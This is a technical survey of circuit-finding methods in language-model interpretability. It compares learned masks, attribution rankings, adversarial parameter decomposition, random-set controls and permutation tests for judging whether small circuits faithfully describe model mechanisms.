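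Accuracy does not capture every difference between a circuit and the model. The two circuits gave the same answer as the model on only 90 and 91 per cent of the prompts, on a task with two possible answers. Bhaskar and colleagues did not run an attribution method on CodeLlama, so the result shows that masks can work at this scale, but not that they find smaller circuits than a ranking would. Training needed 32 H100 processors. Even about 1,000 edges were too many to interpret fully, and the researchers examined only a small region by hand.

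### Weights, edges and zero ablation

The size of a learned circuit, like that of an attributed one, depends on the unit counted. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, trained masks over both the edges and the individual weights of GPT-2 small, a method they call DiscoGP. For the indirect-object task, a mask over weights alone kept 1.87 per cent of the weights and all of the edges. Masks over both kept 1.79 per cent of the weights and 2.03 per cent of the edges.

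DiscoGP rounds each mask value whenever the model runs, but computes gradients as if it hadn't. The three terms of its loss reward the circuit for giving the model's own answer, penalise the circuit's size, and reward the rest of the model for spreading its probability evenly over the possible answers, which makes a knock-out test part of the training.

Yu and colleagues replaced everything outside a circuit with zeros and measured accuracy. The table compares DiscoGP with the search by Conmy and colleagues at similar numbers of edges.

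| Task | Search: edges kept | Accuracy | Edge masks: edges kept | Accuracy | Edge and weight masks: edges kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 3.02% | 85.2% | 2.87% | 95.5% | 2.98% | 98.0% |
| Indirect object | 2.45% | 51.6% | 2.97% | 100% | 2.03% | 100% |
| Facts, such as capital cities | 2.55% | 0.1% | 3.15% | 96.6% | 2.09% | 98.5% |

The learned circuits clearly perform better under zero ablation, but they were trained under it. The search selected edges by substituting activations from other inputs, and Miller and colleagues found that such a mismatch between selection and evaluation can make a search look worse than it is. Yu and colleagues also did not test an attribution ranking.

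The DiscoGP paper defends zero ablation as the stricter test. It argues that replacing activations with those from other sentences leaves most of the information in place, because on indirect-object sentences the replacements had a cosine similarity of 0.996 to the originals. But two sentences that differ in one name should produce nearly the same activations, and the small difference may contain all the information the task needs. Zero ablation does require the circuit to supply more of the information itself, which is one reason not to compare DiscoGP's 2 per cent of edges with Edge Pruning's 1.2 per cent.

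The third term of the loss had mixed success. On the agreement task, removing the circuit of edges and weights lowered the model's accuracy to 26 per cent, while removing the circuit from the search left it at 54.6 per cent. On the indirect-object task, removing either circuit left accuracy at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing between the two names.

### Feature masks in Gemma 9B

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from the MATS research programme, compares masks with integrated gradients. Both methods chose from the same sparse autoencoder features and were tested on the same four tasks, with the features they did not choose replaced by their averages at each token position. The tasks were subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, indirect-object identification, and two that involved predicting the output of short Python programs.

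Masks recovered more of the logit difference with fewer features than integrated gradients did on all four tasks. The gap was small for agreement and large for a task where the program looks up a name in a dictionary. On that task, circuits from integrated gradients never recovered more than half of the model's performance. This comparison is better evidence for joint selection than Edge Pruning's ratio of 2.65 because it uses an attribution method as the baseline and changes only how the features are chosen.

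One of the learned circuits reached a faithfulness of 95 per cent with fewer than 20 features. This size is not directly comparable with the 86 nodes in the circuit of Marks and colleagues, because the two circuits describe different things. Marks and colleagues placed autoencoders on every layer's attention, feed-forward and residual outputs from layer 2 onwards. The Gemma researchers placed only four, all in the residual stream and about ten layers apart. All the attention heads and neurons between them kept running but did not count towards the circuit's size. Such a circuit shows what information the model needs at four points, but not how the model computes it. The Gemma counts are stricter in one respect, because the circuits had to work without error nodes.

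The indirect-object task needed many more features because a name has to pass through all four autoencoders to reach the output, so each name needs at least one feature at every stage, even where the model does nothing with the name. A few large units can describe such a task more compactly, since one attention head can copy any name.

The researchers also tested whether the model needs the features the mask selected. Ablating a 55-feature agreement circuit in the full model reduced the logit difference to zero. In the wider knock-out comparison, integrated gradients did about as well as masks, and slightly better in some cases. The masks' advantage was therefore in sufficiency, which they were trained for.

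In the dictionary task, the circuit relied on features that detect repeated words. If the requested name had appeared before, the model returned a value, and otherwise it predicted an error message. This suggested that the model could be fooled by a name that appeared only as a value. The researchers asked it to look up "Ethan" in a dictionary where "Ethan" was a value but not a key. The model gave the correct continuation, an error message, a probability of 8 per cent, and gave the start of a number 66 per cent. The report shows only one such prompt, but the prediction was about the intact model, so no keep-only test could have confirmed it.

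### Matryoshka Attribution

A mask trained for one size doesn't give a size-faithfulness curve. Arora and colleagues designed Matryoshka Attribution to learn a single ranking that works at every size. Each component has a score s. At every training step, the method draws a random budget k and converts the scores into mask values:

z = σ(s + c)

σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The method chooses c so that the mask values add up to the budget k. With scores of 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of 1, c is −1.11 and the mask values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, c is 1.11 and the mask values are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. The loss needs no penalty on size because the budget fixes the number of components.

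A component's score rises if turning it up improves the behaviour more than turning up the average component would. Components near the cut-off get the largest updates. All the scores start equal, and the researchers prove that with plain gradient descent the first update is, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Later updates depend on which components already rank highly. Comparing the learned ranking with one from integrated gradients therefore shows roughly how much a ranking gains from taking the other components into account.

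For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Matryoshka Attribution had an average CPR of 6.2 over eight tasks, compared with 1.5 for integrated gradients. CPR is the benchmark's average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, but it depends mostly on large circuits, so the table compares the methods by compactness, which gives small ones more weight.

| Method | Heads and feed-forward blocks | Edges | Neurons | Features |
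|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.27 | not tested | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, all budgets equally likely | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, small budgets more likely | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Node or Edge Pruning, one target size | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The values are averages over 8 to 12 combinations of task and model, and only values within a column are comparable. Plain attribution patching is clearly worse than a learned ranking. Integrated gradients are nearly as good as a learned ranking at small sizes, and slightly better for edges. They also beat the default version of Matryoshka Attribution on neurons and features, because that version rarely trains on small budgets. Drawing small budgets more often during training closes the gap but lowers CPR, from 6.2 to 3.9 for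 neurons.

These results weaken the general argument for judging components together. If duplicates like P and P′ regularly filled the top of attribution rankings, learning should help most at small sizes, where every wasted place matters. Here, learning added at most 0.03. Compactness may understate the benefit because it doesn't account for the size of the margin. The Gemma experiments, which measured how much of the logit difference remained, showed a clearer advantage for masks.

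The low scores for Node and Edge Pruning also need careful interpretation. For neurons and features, Node Pruning was trained to remove 90 per cent of the components, but much of the compactness score comes from circuits far smaller than the remaining 10 per cent. Arora and colleagues therefore trained separate masks for a range of sizes. For heads and feed-forward blocks, this reduced Node Pruning's deficit in CPR from 0.44 to 0.21. It also improved compactness, though not enough to match Matryoshka Attribution, and took about 50 times as much computation.

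The separate masks were almost nested. On average, 90 per cent of the components in a smaller Node Pruning circuit also appeared in a larger one, compared with 97 per cent for DBM. The masks in Gemma showed the same pattern. If the best small circuit had little in common with the best large one, no single ranking could produce both. The nesting suggests that ranking components is a reasonable format, and that attribution methods lose faithfulness mainly because of the scores they assign.

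Matryoshka Attribution takes about as much computation as integrated gradients. For heads and feed-forward blocks, it used 500 backward passes per task, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 for integrated gradients with ten steps. It used 5,000 for edges, and both methods had a budget of 5,000 for neurons and features. Ablating each head and block separately took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes. These counts exclude tuning, which integrated gradients hardly needs. With one optimiser constant at its usual value of 10⁻⁸, Matryoshka Attribution did worse than integrated gradients on small neuron circuits, so the researchers had to raise the constant to 10⁻².

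The same constant also affected which neurons Matryoshka Attribution found. Earlier intervention experiments had identified neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that help compute sums, months, weekdays and hours. With the larger constant, Matryoshka Attribution ranked these neurons at least as highly as integrated gradients did. With the smaller constant, it found them no more often than chance, nor did the other mask methods do better than chance. Agreement with earlier work is an imperfect standard, but this result suggests that training may not always improve on gradient scores.

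The overshoot in faithfulness comes from the training objective, which by default is to maximize the logit difference. When Arora and colleagues trained Matryoshka Attribution to match the model's predictions instead, the average CPR over ten tasks fell from 1.67 to 0.98, while compactness stayed at 0.52. At least for heads and feed-forward blocks, this change apparently removes most of the overshoot without making circuits larger.

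Changing the training objective can also improve knock-out results. A version trained by ablating the highest-ranked components did better when the test ablated them, but worse on the keep-only test. This supports the explanation Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave for Matryoshka Attribution's weaker knock-out results.

The results also depend on the type of ablation. When Arora and colleagues used zero ablation for both training and testing, Matryoshka Attribution still performed well, but the integrated-gradients approach performed much worse. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation then did much better. The near-tie in the table therefore holds for replacement values from a partner sentence, but may not hold for other ablations.

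### Small circuits in changed models

All these methods search for a circuit in a model whose weights stay fixed. Researchers can also train the model to have smaller circuits. They can train a transformer with most of its weights held at zero, so that each neuron has few connections, or continue training an existing model with a penalty on the number of attention links or active components. Arora and colleagues propose related future work that would train the model and its component scores together.

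A small circuit in such a model doesn't show that an attribution method overestimated the circuit in an ordinary one. If the same search, with the same ablation and at the same faithfulness, finds a circuit of 200 neurons in the original model and 20 in the changed one, the difference comes from the model. If the search method also changes, the comparison can't separate its effect from the model's.

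A model that has been trained further must also be checked against the original, because matching outputs do not show that the two work in the same way. In the two-route model, where A and B each carry the answer, further training could delete B without changing any output. The circuit that is both sufficient and necessary would then shrink from two components to one. This smaller circuit would correctly describe the new model but omit the original's second route.

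Even in the changed model, the reported size is only an upper limit until researchers have checked whether a smaller part of the circuit is equally faithful. Training that removes redundant routes could also make attribution more accurate, because fewer components would compensate when another is removed. A ranking that works well after such training therefore may not work in the original model.

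Masking individual weights falls between selecting components and changing the model. DiscoGP either keeps a weight or sets it to zero, but zeroing some of an attention head's weights can make the head compute something it didn't compute before. A mask over whole heads or edges can't change a component in this way, although it can still give the component unusual inputs.

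## Whether a small learned circuit shows what the model does

A learned circuit works in unusual conditions, with most of the model switched off. Anyone who wants to conclude from it how the intact model works has to argue roughly like this:

1. These components reproduce the behaviour with everything else switched off.
2. The search found no smaller set that does so.
3. Therefore the model uses these components to produce the behaviour.

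The first two statements report measurements. The conclusion also assumes that the components do the same job alone as they do in the intact model, and that the model doesn't produce the behaviour in some other way. The second assumption is risky because a search may find only one of two redundant routes that the model uses. Recent experiments also cast doubt on the rest of the argument.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

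A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated work by Gao and colleagues, who in 2025 trained transformers with most of their weights held at zero. In these weight-sparse models, a trained mask selects a small circuit of nodes for each task. The main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model with the same loss, and the circuits looked interpretable. The researcher then checked whether the circuits were faithful.

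In the simplest task, the model reads a clause about a person, such as "when Rita went home", and continues with "she" or "he". A circuit of about 10 nodes can do this. The researcher then changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and trained a new mask while keeping the model's weights fixed. Nothing in the model's training had taught it this rule, but training the mask still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that follows it with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

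The mask probably creates the behaviour by removing certain nodes. Many nodes carry some trace of the name's gender, and each pushes the logits of many words slightly up or down. In the intact model, the pushes towards "is" and away from it can cancel. A mask can keep the nodes that push one way and remove those that push the other way. There are many possible selections, since even 1,000 nodes contain about 2 × 10⁵⁷ different sets of 30. A researcher who works on splitting up model weights reported a similar problem in other large graphs, where a search can reach almost any result by ablating important nodes whose effects cancel.

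The nonsense circuit is about three times as large as the real one, so size is still somewhat informative. But the nonsense circuit has only 30 nodes, which is small by the standards of the field, and it performs a task the model has no mechanism for. Passing a keep-only test is therefore weak evidence that a circuit shows what the model does when the search trained the mask to pass that test.

Earlier researchers had found masks that make networks with random weights do well on image tasks. One reader of the replication objected that such results prove little, because a big enough heap of scrap will contain a piece that works as a screw, yet one can still learn what real screws are for by looking at them. The objection is fair, since a trained model does contain real mechanisms and a mask may well find them. But a keep-only test can give the same score to a real mechanism and an accidental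 one.

### Components that change their role

In one circuit for the pronoun task, all the attention runs through a single head. In the intact model, this head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit has none of the nodes that determine where the head attends, so the head attends equally to every position and averages over the whole prompt. It still picks up the name, because the nodes that supply its content respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. The circuit therefore gets the right pronoun without the selective attention to the name that the intact model uses.

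Individual nodes also played different roles in the circuit and the intact model. The second task was a simplified form of indirect-object identification, with prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", where the right continuation is "him" because Leo is male. One node in the circuit detects the gender of the first name and suppresses "him" if the name is female. In the intact model, the same node's activation at the last position doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't have that function. Another node responds to female names in the circuit but to male names in the intact model. In the third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, one node detects questions in the circuit but not in the intact model.

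People who label a circuit's nodes by their activity inside the circuit would get all three of these wrong. Comparing each node's activations in the circuit with its activations in the intact model would reveal the problem, and would take only one more run on each prompt.

### Circuits that follow a different rule

In the prompts used to find circuits for the second task, one name was always male and the other female. Two rules therefore give the right answer, choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or choosing the one that doesn't match the second's. The rules disagree only when both names have the same gender.

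On same-gender prompts, the model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when the researcher counted only "him" and "her", compared with 0.89 on the original kind of prompt, so it can't be relying on the second rule alone. He then trained 100 masks that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data, and 77 reached a low loss. Many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as the second rule would.

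All 77 circuits reproduce the behaviour on the prompts used to find them. A better set of prompts would probably have excluded the second rule, so the problem is partly the choice of prompts. But researchers can only add such prompts if they have thought of the alternative rule, and they may not think of it when the behaviour is unfamiliar.

### How the test makes circuits smaller

The size of the smallest circuit depends on details of the keep-only test that have little to do with the model's mechanism. One is normalisation, in which each layer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before reading it. Ablation shrinks the stream, so this division enlarges whatever the circuit still writes.

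Suppose 50 nodes each write 0.1 in the direction that favours the right word, for a total of 5, and the stream has a size of 10. Dividing by that size makes their contribution 0.5. A circuit with only five of these nodes writes a total of 0.5. If the rest of the stream has shrunk so that the whole stream has a size of 1, the division again gives 0.5, and the five nodes appear to contribute as much as all 50. If the divisor were held at its original value of 10, they would contribute only 0.05.

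The replication confirmed that the stream before the last normalisation was smaller in the pruned models. When the researcher froze the divisors at their values in the intact model, it took much larger circuits to reach the same loss. Attribution graphs already freeze these divisors, so they avoid this problem.

However, freezing the divisors did not reliably produce the right rule. The circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. The researcher had tuned the pruning settings separately for each condition, so luck in choosing the settings may explain part of the difference.

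The choice of replacement values also had a large effect. Gao and colleagues had used averages, but the replication switched to zeros because they gave smaller circuits in nearly every comparison. The researcher later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task instead of 10. Zeros may allow smaller circuits because averages from the discarded nodes keep adding to the stream, which keeps it large and gives the circuit a constant background to overcome. Zero ablation is therefore not always a stricter test than using averages, contrary to the DiscoGP paper.

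The researcher limits his conclusions to the pruning method and leaves open whether training with sparse weights makes a model easier to understand. He did not test attribution graphs, but he expects them to be more faithful because their pruning doesn't directly optimise the model's output. This is reasonable, since a method that scores each node once is less likely to select sets of nodes whose errors happen to cancel.

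He also checked whether the circuits contained the 20 nodes that did the most damage when ablated alone, and all the circuits he looked at did badly. However, many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning. He suspects that they mainly keep activations in their normal range, so a circuit without them might still describe the interesting part of the computation.

### Circuits that vary with the data

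A different sample of examples can also lead to a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change for attribution patching and three related methods, using three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets from each original dataset by sampling with replacement, and found a circuit for each new dataset.

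They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.56, which for two circuits of equal size means about 72 per cent of the edges in one also appear in the other. Circuits were more stable when the researchers reworded the prompts (0.80) or generated new datasets (0.79).

Some of this variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of ablating an edge varied across inputs, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. The estimates from attribution patching often had a standard deviation larger than their mean, so using a small sample can easily change how the edges rank.

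Changing the method's settings had an even greater effect. Méloux and colleagues found two circuits for the task about years in the chat-tuned Llama, one with 28 edges and the other with 10, by changing how scores were combined across examples and which replacement values were used. The circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their answers differed from the model's on similar shares of inputs, 19 and 20 per cent.

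This is less damaging than it looks, because the type of ablation partly defines the task. Many of the circuits also matched the model poorly. Those found from resampled data disagreed with it on an average of 44 per cent of inputs, and better circuits might vary less. Méloux and colleagues add that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally valid, because it may come from small samples or rough estimates. Their index counts every edge equally, so it could miss a stable core of edges if the rest vary.

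The 77 masks are stronger evidence that a search can return circuits that work differently, because every search used the same data and settings. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. A stable circuit may still not be the mechanism, because a biased search can return the same wrong circuit every time.

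### An adversary that switches components back on

In response to the replication, a researcher who had seen similar problems elsewhere suggested a stricter test. Someone first chooses which components to keep in the circuit. An optimiser, called the adversary, then chooses which discarded components to switch back on to disrupt the behaviour the most. The circuit passes only if the model still shows the behaviour.

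Niels and Iván, two participants in the MATS research programme, illustrate the difference with a toy model that adds up the outputs of three components. Component A performs the task, and the other two always output −1 and +1. The table shows what happens when the circuit contains only A.

| Discarded components that are on | Output |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| Both | A |
| Only −1 | A − 1 |
| Only +1 | A + 1 |

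The keep-only test covers only the first row, so A passes. An adversary would switch on one of the other two components and spoil the output, so a circuit must contain all three to survive. With 20 discarded components, there are about a million on-off combinations, and the keep-only test tries one of them.

Niels and Iván instead think the example shows that a good definition of a minimal circuit should reject the set of three, because A does equally well alone. That is reasonable for this model, since the other two components cancel on every input. But in a real network, a mask can also leave out components that cancel only on the prompts used for the search, which hides their effect on other prompts.

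The result of the adversary's test also depends on how one divides the model into components. If the −1 and +1 form a single component, its output is always zero, and A passes the stricter test by itself.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this test into the training of the components themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, came out in May 2026 from Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability. It splits each of the model's weight matrices into simple pieces called subcomponents:

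W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input (v) and writes to one direction in its output (u). The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small.

A second network looks at the model's activations and gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position. During training, the model runs with each subcomponent multiplied by

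m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is another number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 for any value of r, and the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, then m equals r, so the subcomponent can be off, on or anywhere in between. Part of the training draws r at random, and part lets an adversary choose it to push the predictions as far as possible from the original model's. Training also rewards low importance values. A subcomponent can therefore get an importance of 0 only if the output stays roughly the same at any strength the adversary tries.

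Bushnaq and colleagues explain that an ordinary keep-only test would not be enough, because a decomposition could contain a separate piece for every training input, each reproducing the model's output on that input alone. Every piece would pass its keep-only test, yet together they would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. Random or adversarial ablation would expose this, because the pieces for other inputs would be partly on and would ruin the output. They also report that near-perfect keep-only results are trivial to achieve in practice if training rewards them.

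The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one prompt and another set explains it on a second prompt, the two sets together should reproduce the output on both. This doesn't follow from a keep-only test, because adding the second set may change the output on the first prompt.

### Six subcomponents or 150

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, then compares the two kinds of test on single prompts. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers searched twice for a circuit that predicts "her". The search with everything else turned off kept six subcomponents, and the search with an adversary kept 150.

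| Discarded subcomponents | Probability of "her", circuit of 6 | Probability of "her", circuit of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Chosen by the adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that the princess is female from one word to the next, and the other two respond to "lost" and promote a pronoun. The six are sufficient by the usual standard, but they do not suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. With everything else off, both circuits also give their predicted word a much higher probability than the full model does, so the keep-only test leaves out whatever lowers that probability in the full model.

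In a second example, the prompt "< u , v >", the model predicts the closing bracket after "v" with a probability of 0.547. The adversarial search kept 158 subcomponents, including five that write the output of attention in layer 1. Ablating these five in the intact model reduced the probability to 0.015, so the prediction depends on them. The keep-only test failed to show this, because removing the five from the circuit with everything else off left the probability at about 1. In the adversarial test, removing them reduced the probability to 0.021, consistent with the result in the intact model.

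Bushnaq and colleagues expect most learned masks to fail against an adversary. That seems likely given these results, but the examples come from one small model, and the researchers did not run an adversary on circuits from other studies. An adversary could still lower the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443 in the 150-subcomponent circuit, so that circuit is missing something and 150 is not a definitive size.

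### How strong the adversary should be

An adversary with no restrictions would reject circuits that most researchers would accept. A model may contain many mechanisms that are idle on a given input but still add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 idle mechanisms each add either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their sum typically has a magnitude of about 1. An adversary that switches off all the negative ones leaves a sum of about 5,000 × 0.01, or 50, which can easily change the output even though the mechanisms are idle.

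Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit how closely the adversary can adapt to a single input by making it choose one set of strengths for a whole batch in their evaluations. Random noise differs between inputs, so strengths that exploit the noise on one input will usually fail on the rest, while a real fault in the decomposition should show up on many inputs.

Even with this restriction, the decomposition is only moderately robust. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after the adversary had optimised for 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. The researchers would like more robustness but have no principled way to say how much is enough. As with faithfulness, a circuit's size under this test means little unless the adversary's strength is also reported.

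### Comparison with transcoders

Despite the stricter test, VPD raised the model's prediction loss less than ordinary and cross-layer transcoders did for a given number of active units. The comparison used transcoders trained on the same small model, with all four feed-forward blocks replaced at once. Because a subcomponent and a transcoder feature differ in size, the comparison was made by active units per weight matrix, active units per reconstructed block, and active parameters. VPD had the smaller rise in loss on all three.

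The comparison favours VPD because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reconstruct each layer. When all the methods had the same training objective, VPD no longer did better in every case. It kept an advantage only when the test differed from the training objective, which the transcoders tended to overfit. This suggests that explanations can be robust to an adversary without having to be larger, but not that VPD gives the smallest ones.

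VPD's count also depends less on the size of the dictionary. Versions trained with between half and four times as many subcomponents available used about the same number. Larger transcoders, in contrast, split their features into narrower ones. The main decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important at any one token position.

The reconstruction is still far from complete. With only the important subcomponents on, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original reached losses in that range after about a tenth of its training.

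### Uses of a sufficient set

A sufficient set can help people predict or control a model even if it isn't the whole mechanism. The six subcomponents for the princess prompt leave out most of the computation, but they also predict "her" after "The lady lost", which wasn't used in the search. Ablating one of them in the intact model changes the top prediction from "her" to "his", so the circuit does identify a component that controls the answer.

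The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing the output direction of a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked but had some side effects. An adapter trained on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and the side effects than the edit did. An adapter trained on 10 examples did better than the edit near the emoticons but worse on other text. The researchers had picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so other edits may be harder.

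*exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a case study from a hackathon, describes a similar use. Restricting fine-tuning to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German improved performance. Both edits used subcomponents that VPD had trained against an adversary, so they are better evidence about the value of that decomposition than about small circuits from ordinary masks.

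Learned circuits have a mixed record of predicting what the model does. Researchers used the dictionary circuit in Gemma to find a prompt that fooled the intact model. In the replication, the circuits with the wrong rule implied that the model would fail on same-gender prompts, but it usually succeeds on them. Both predictions were easy to check on the intact model, and a new prediction that proves correct is better evidence for a circuit than a high score on the prompts used to find it.

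Bushnaq and colleagues propose a similar practical standard, under which a decomposition is robust enough if it withstands the ablations people plan to make on the inputs they care about. By that standard, a short description can leave out components that are only slightly involved and still be useful, because it predicts the model's behaviour in nearly all the cases that matter. They call such a description mostly faithful.

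## Controls of matched size

Researchers compare a circuit's faithfulness with that of other sets of components, because the score alone doesn't show how much the search has found. If a circuit of 50 components has a faithfulness of 0.6, the search has found a great deal if most other sets of 50 score 0, but almost nothing if they score 0.55. The sets should be equal in size because larger sets usually preserve more of a behaviour when everything else is ablated, and do more damage when they are ablated themselves.

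The right control depends on which alternative explanation of the score a researcher wants to rule out. These are the main controls, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random components from the whole model | Any set of this size would do as well |
| Random components of the same types, from the same layers | The circuit scores well only because of where its components are or how large they are |
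| Equally active components | The circuit consists of whatever is most active on the prompt |
| The top components of another ranking, or another task's circuit | A simpler method finds an equally good set, or the components serve every task |
| The same search on a false rule or an untrained network | The search can produce such a circuit whatever the model does |

The layers and types of the components in a random set matter because some components affect a task more than others. A feed-forward block and an attention head may each count as one component, but many tasks depend on the blocks. For this reason, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), which examines claims that two versions of a model share a circuit, matches its random sets on size, layer and kind of layer. It also uses circuits from mismatched tasks as a control.

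Matching a random control to the circuit on activity matters most when the components are features. Most features in a dictionary are off on any given prompt, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. A random draw from the whole dictionary would therefore consist mainly of features whose removal has no effect.

### Why random sets are easy to beat

Random sets are a weak control for small circuits in large models. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons. If a behaviour depends on 200 of them, a random set of 200 contains an average of 0.09 relevant neurons, and about 92 per cent of such sets contain none. Almost any method that finds a few relevant neurons will beat a random set. The control is harder to beat when the components are few and large. A random set of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small contains, on average, almost five of the 26 heads in the indirect-object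 circuit.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared random features with stronger controls. They studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They also used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They ranked sparse autoencoder features separately by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them, then ablated sets of equal size.

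Random features changed 1 per cent of the answers, and features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent. Features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 per cent in a set of 16 and 27 per cent in a set of 54. Most of the probe's top features evidently had little to do with the answers. A researcher with only the random control might have concluded that the probe had found the features behind the model's answers, because its features were six times as effective as random ones.

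A circuit can pass the random control without being unique. All 75 copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found beat all 100 random edge sets of the same size. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to below 0.5% in the other six. Yet many of the edges in these circuits were interchangeable.

In a more extreme example, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports 20 runs of DiscoGP on the indirect-object task in Pythia-160M that differed only in random seed. Of the 11,112 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 50 (0.45 per cent) appeared in all 20. Requiring an edge to appear in every run is strict, and two of the circuits could overlap much more than this. But any of the 20 could have beaten random sets without being the only circuit that works.

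### Counting random sets

A permutation test turns the comparison into a p-value. Researchers draw 99 random sets of the circuit's size, score them on the same prompts, and count how many do at least as well as the circuit:

p = (1 + count) / 100

With 99 random sets, p is 0.01 if none does as well as the circuit and 0.05 if four do. The formula adds 1 because the null hypothesis treats the circuit as one more random set. Under that hypothesis, all 100 sets are equally likely to rank first, so the circuit would do so by chance one time in 100.

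Without the added 1, p would be zero whenever the circuit came first. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, found that many software tools omit the 1, which typically understates p by about one divided by the number of draws. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corrected formula is exact if, among other conditions, the draws all differ from each other and from the original. Distinct draws are easy to get here because two random sets of 200 neurons are almost never the same.

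The choice of 99 draws is mostly for convenience. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* explains that a test at the 5 per cent level has exactly that error rate if 0.05(n + 1) is a whole number, where n is the number of draws. This is true for 19, 99 or 999 draws.

A small p does not show how well the circuit works. If all the random sets score close to 0, circuits with faithfulness of 0.05 and 0.95 can both have a p of 0.01. Researchers should therefore report the scores of the random sets alongside p.

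The test also assumes that the circuit was no more likely to score well than a random draw, but a search selects for high scores. Suppose a search tries 1,000 random sets and returns the best one. That set will beat all of 99 new random sets about 91 per cent of the time (1,000 out of 1,099), giving a p of 0.01, even though all the sets were drawn in the same way. Testing on fresh prompts removes the part of this advantage that comes from luck with particular prompts, but some of it remains because some random sets really are better than others. A small p therefore shows that the circuit is better than a typical random set, but this is far from enough to show that the model has a distinct mechanism.

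A large p is also easy to misread. With 19 draws, a single random set that does as well as the circuit raises p to 0.10, even if the circuit beats the other 18 by a wide margin. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* cautions that failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't show that two things are equivalent.

Testing many components separately also produces false positives. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study. If researchers tested all 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small at the 5 per cent level, about 1,600 would pass by chance even if none mattered. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 32,000, but a permutation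 test would then need at least 639,999 draws per edge to reach that level. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* instead proposes a single threshold for all edges, set to limit the chance of including any false ones.

### Tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six published circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from programs, and four came from trained models. Of those four, the indirect-object and years circuits are in GPT-2 small. The other two are in smaller transformers, one for completing docstrings and one for continuing a repeated sequence (induction).

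Shi and colleagues defined an ideal circuit by three strict tests. First, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on any given example. Second, when the circuit is knocked out, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the intact model's. Third, every edge in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant edge. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant edge, they added a random path to the circuit and removed one of the path's edges.

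The test results for the compiled circuits were largely as expected. Of the circuits from trained models, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, the docstring circuit passed only the minimality test, and the two circuits in GPT-2 small passed none.

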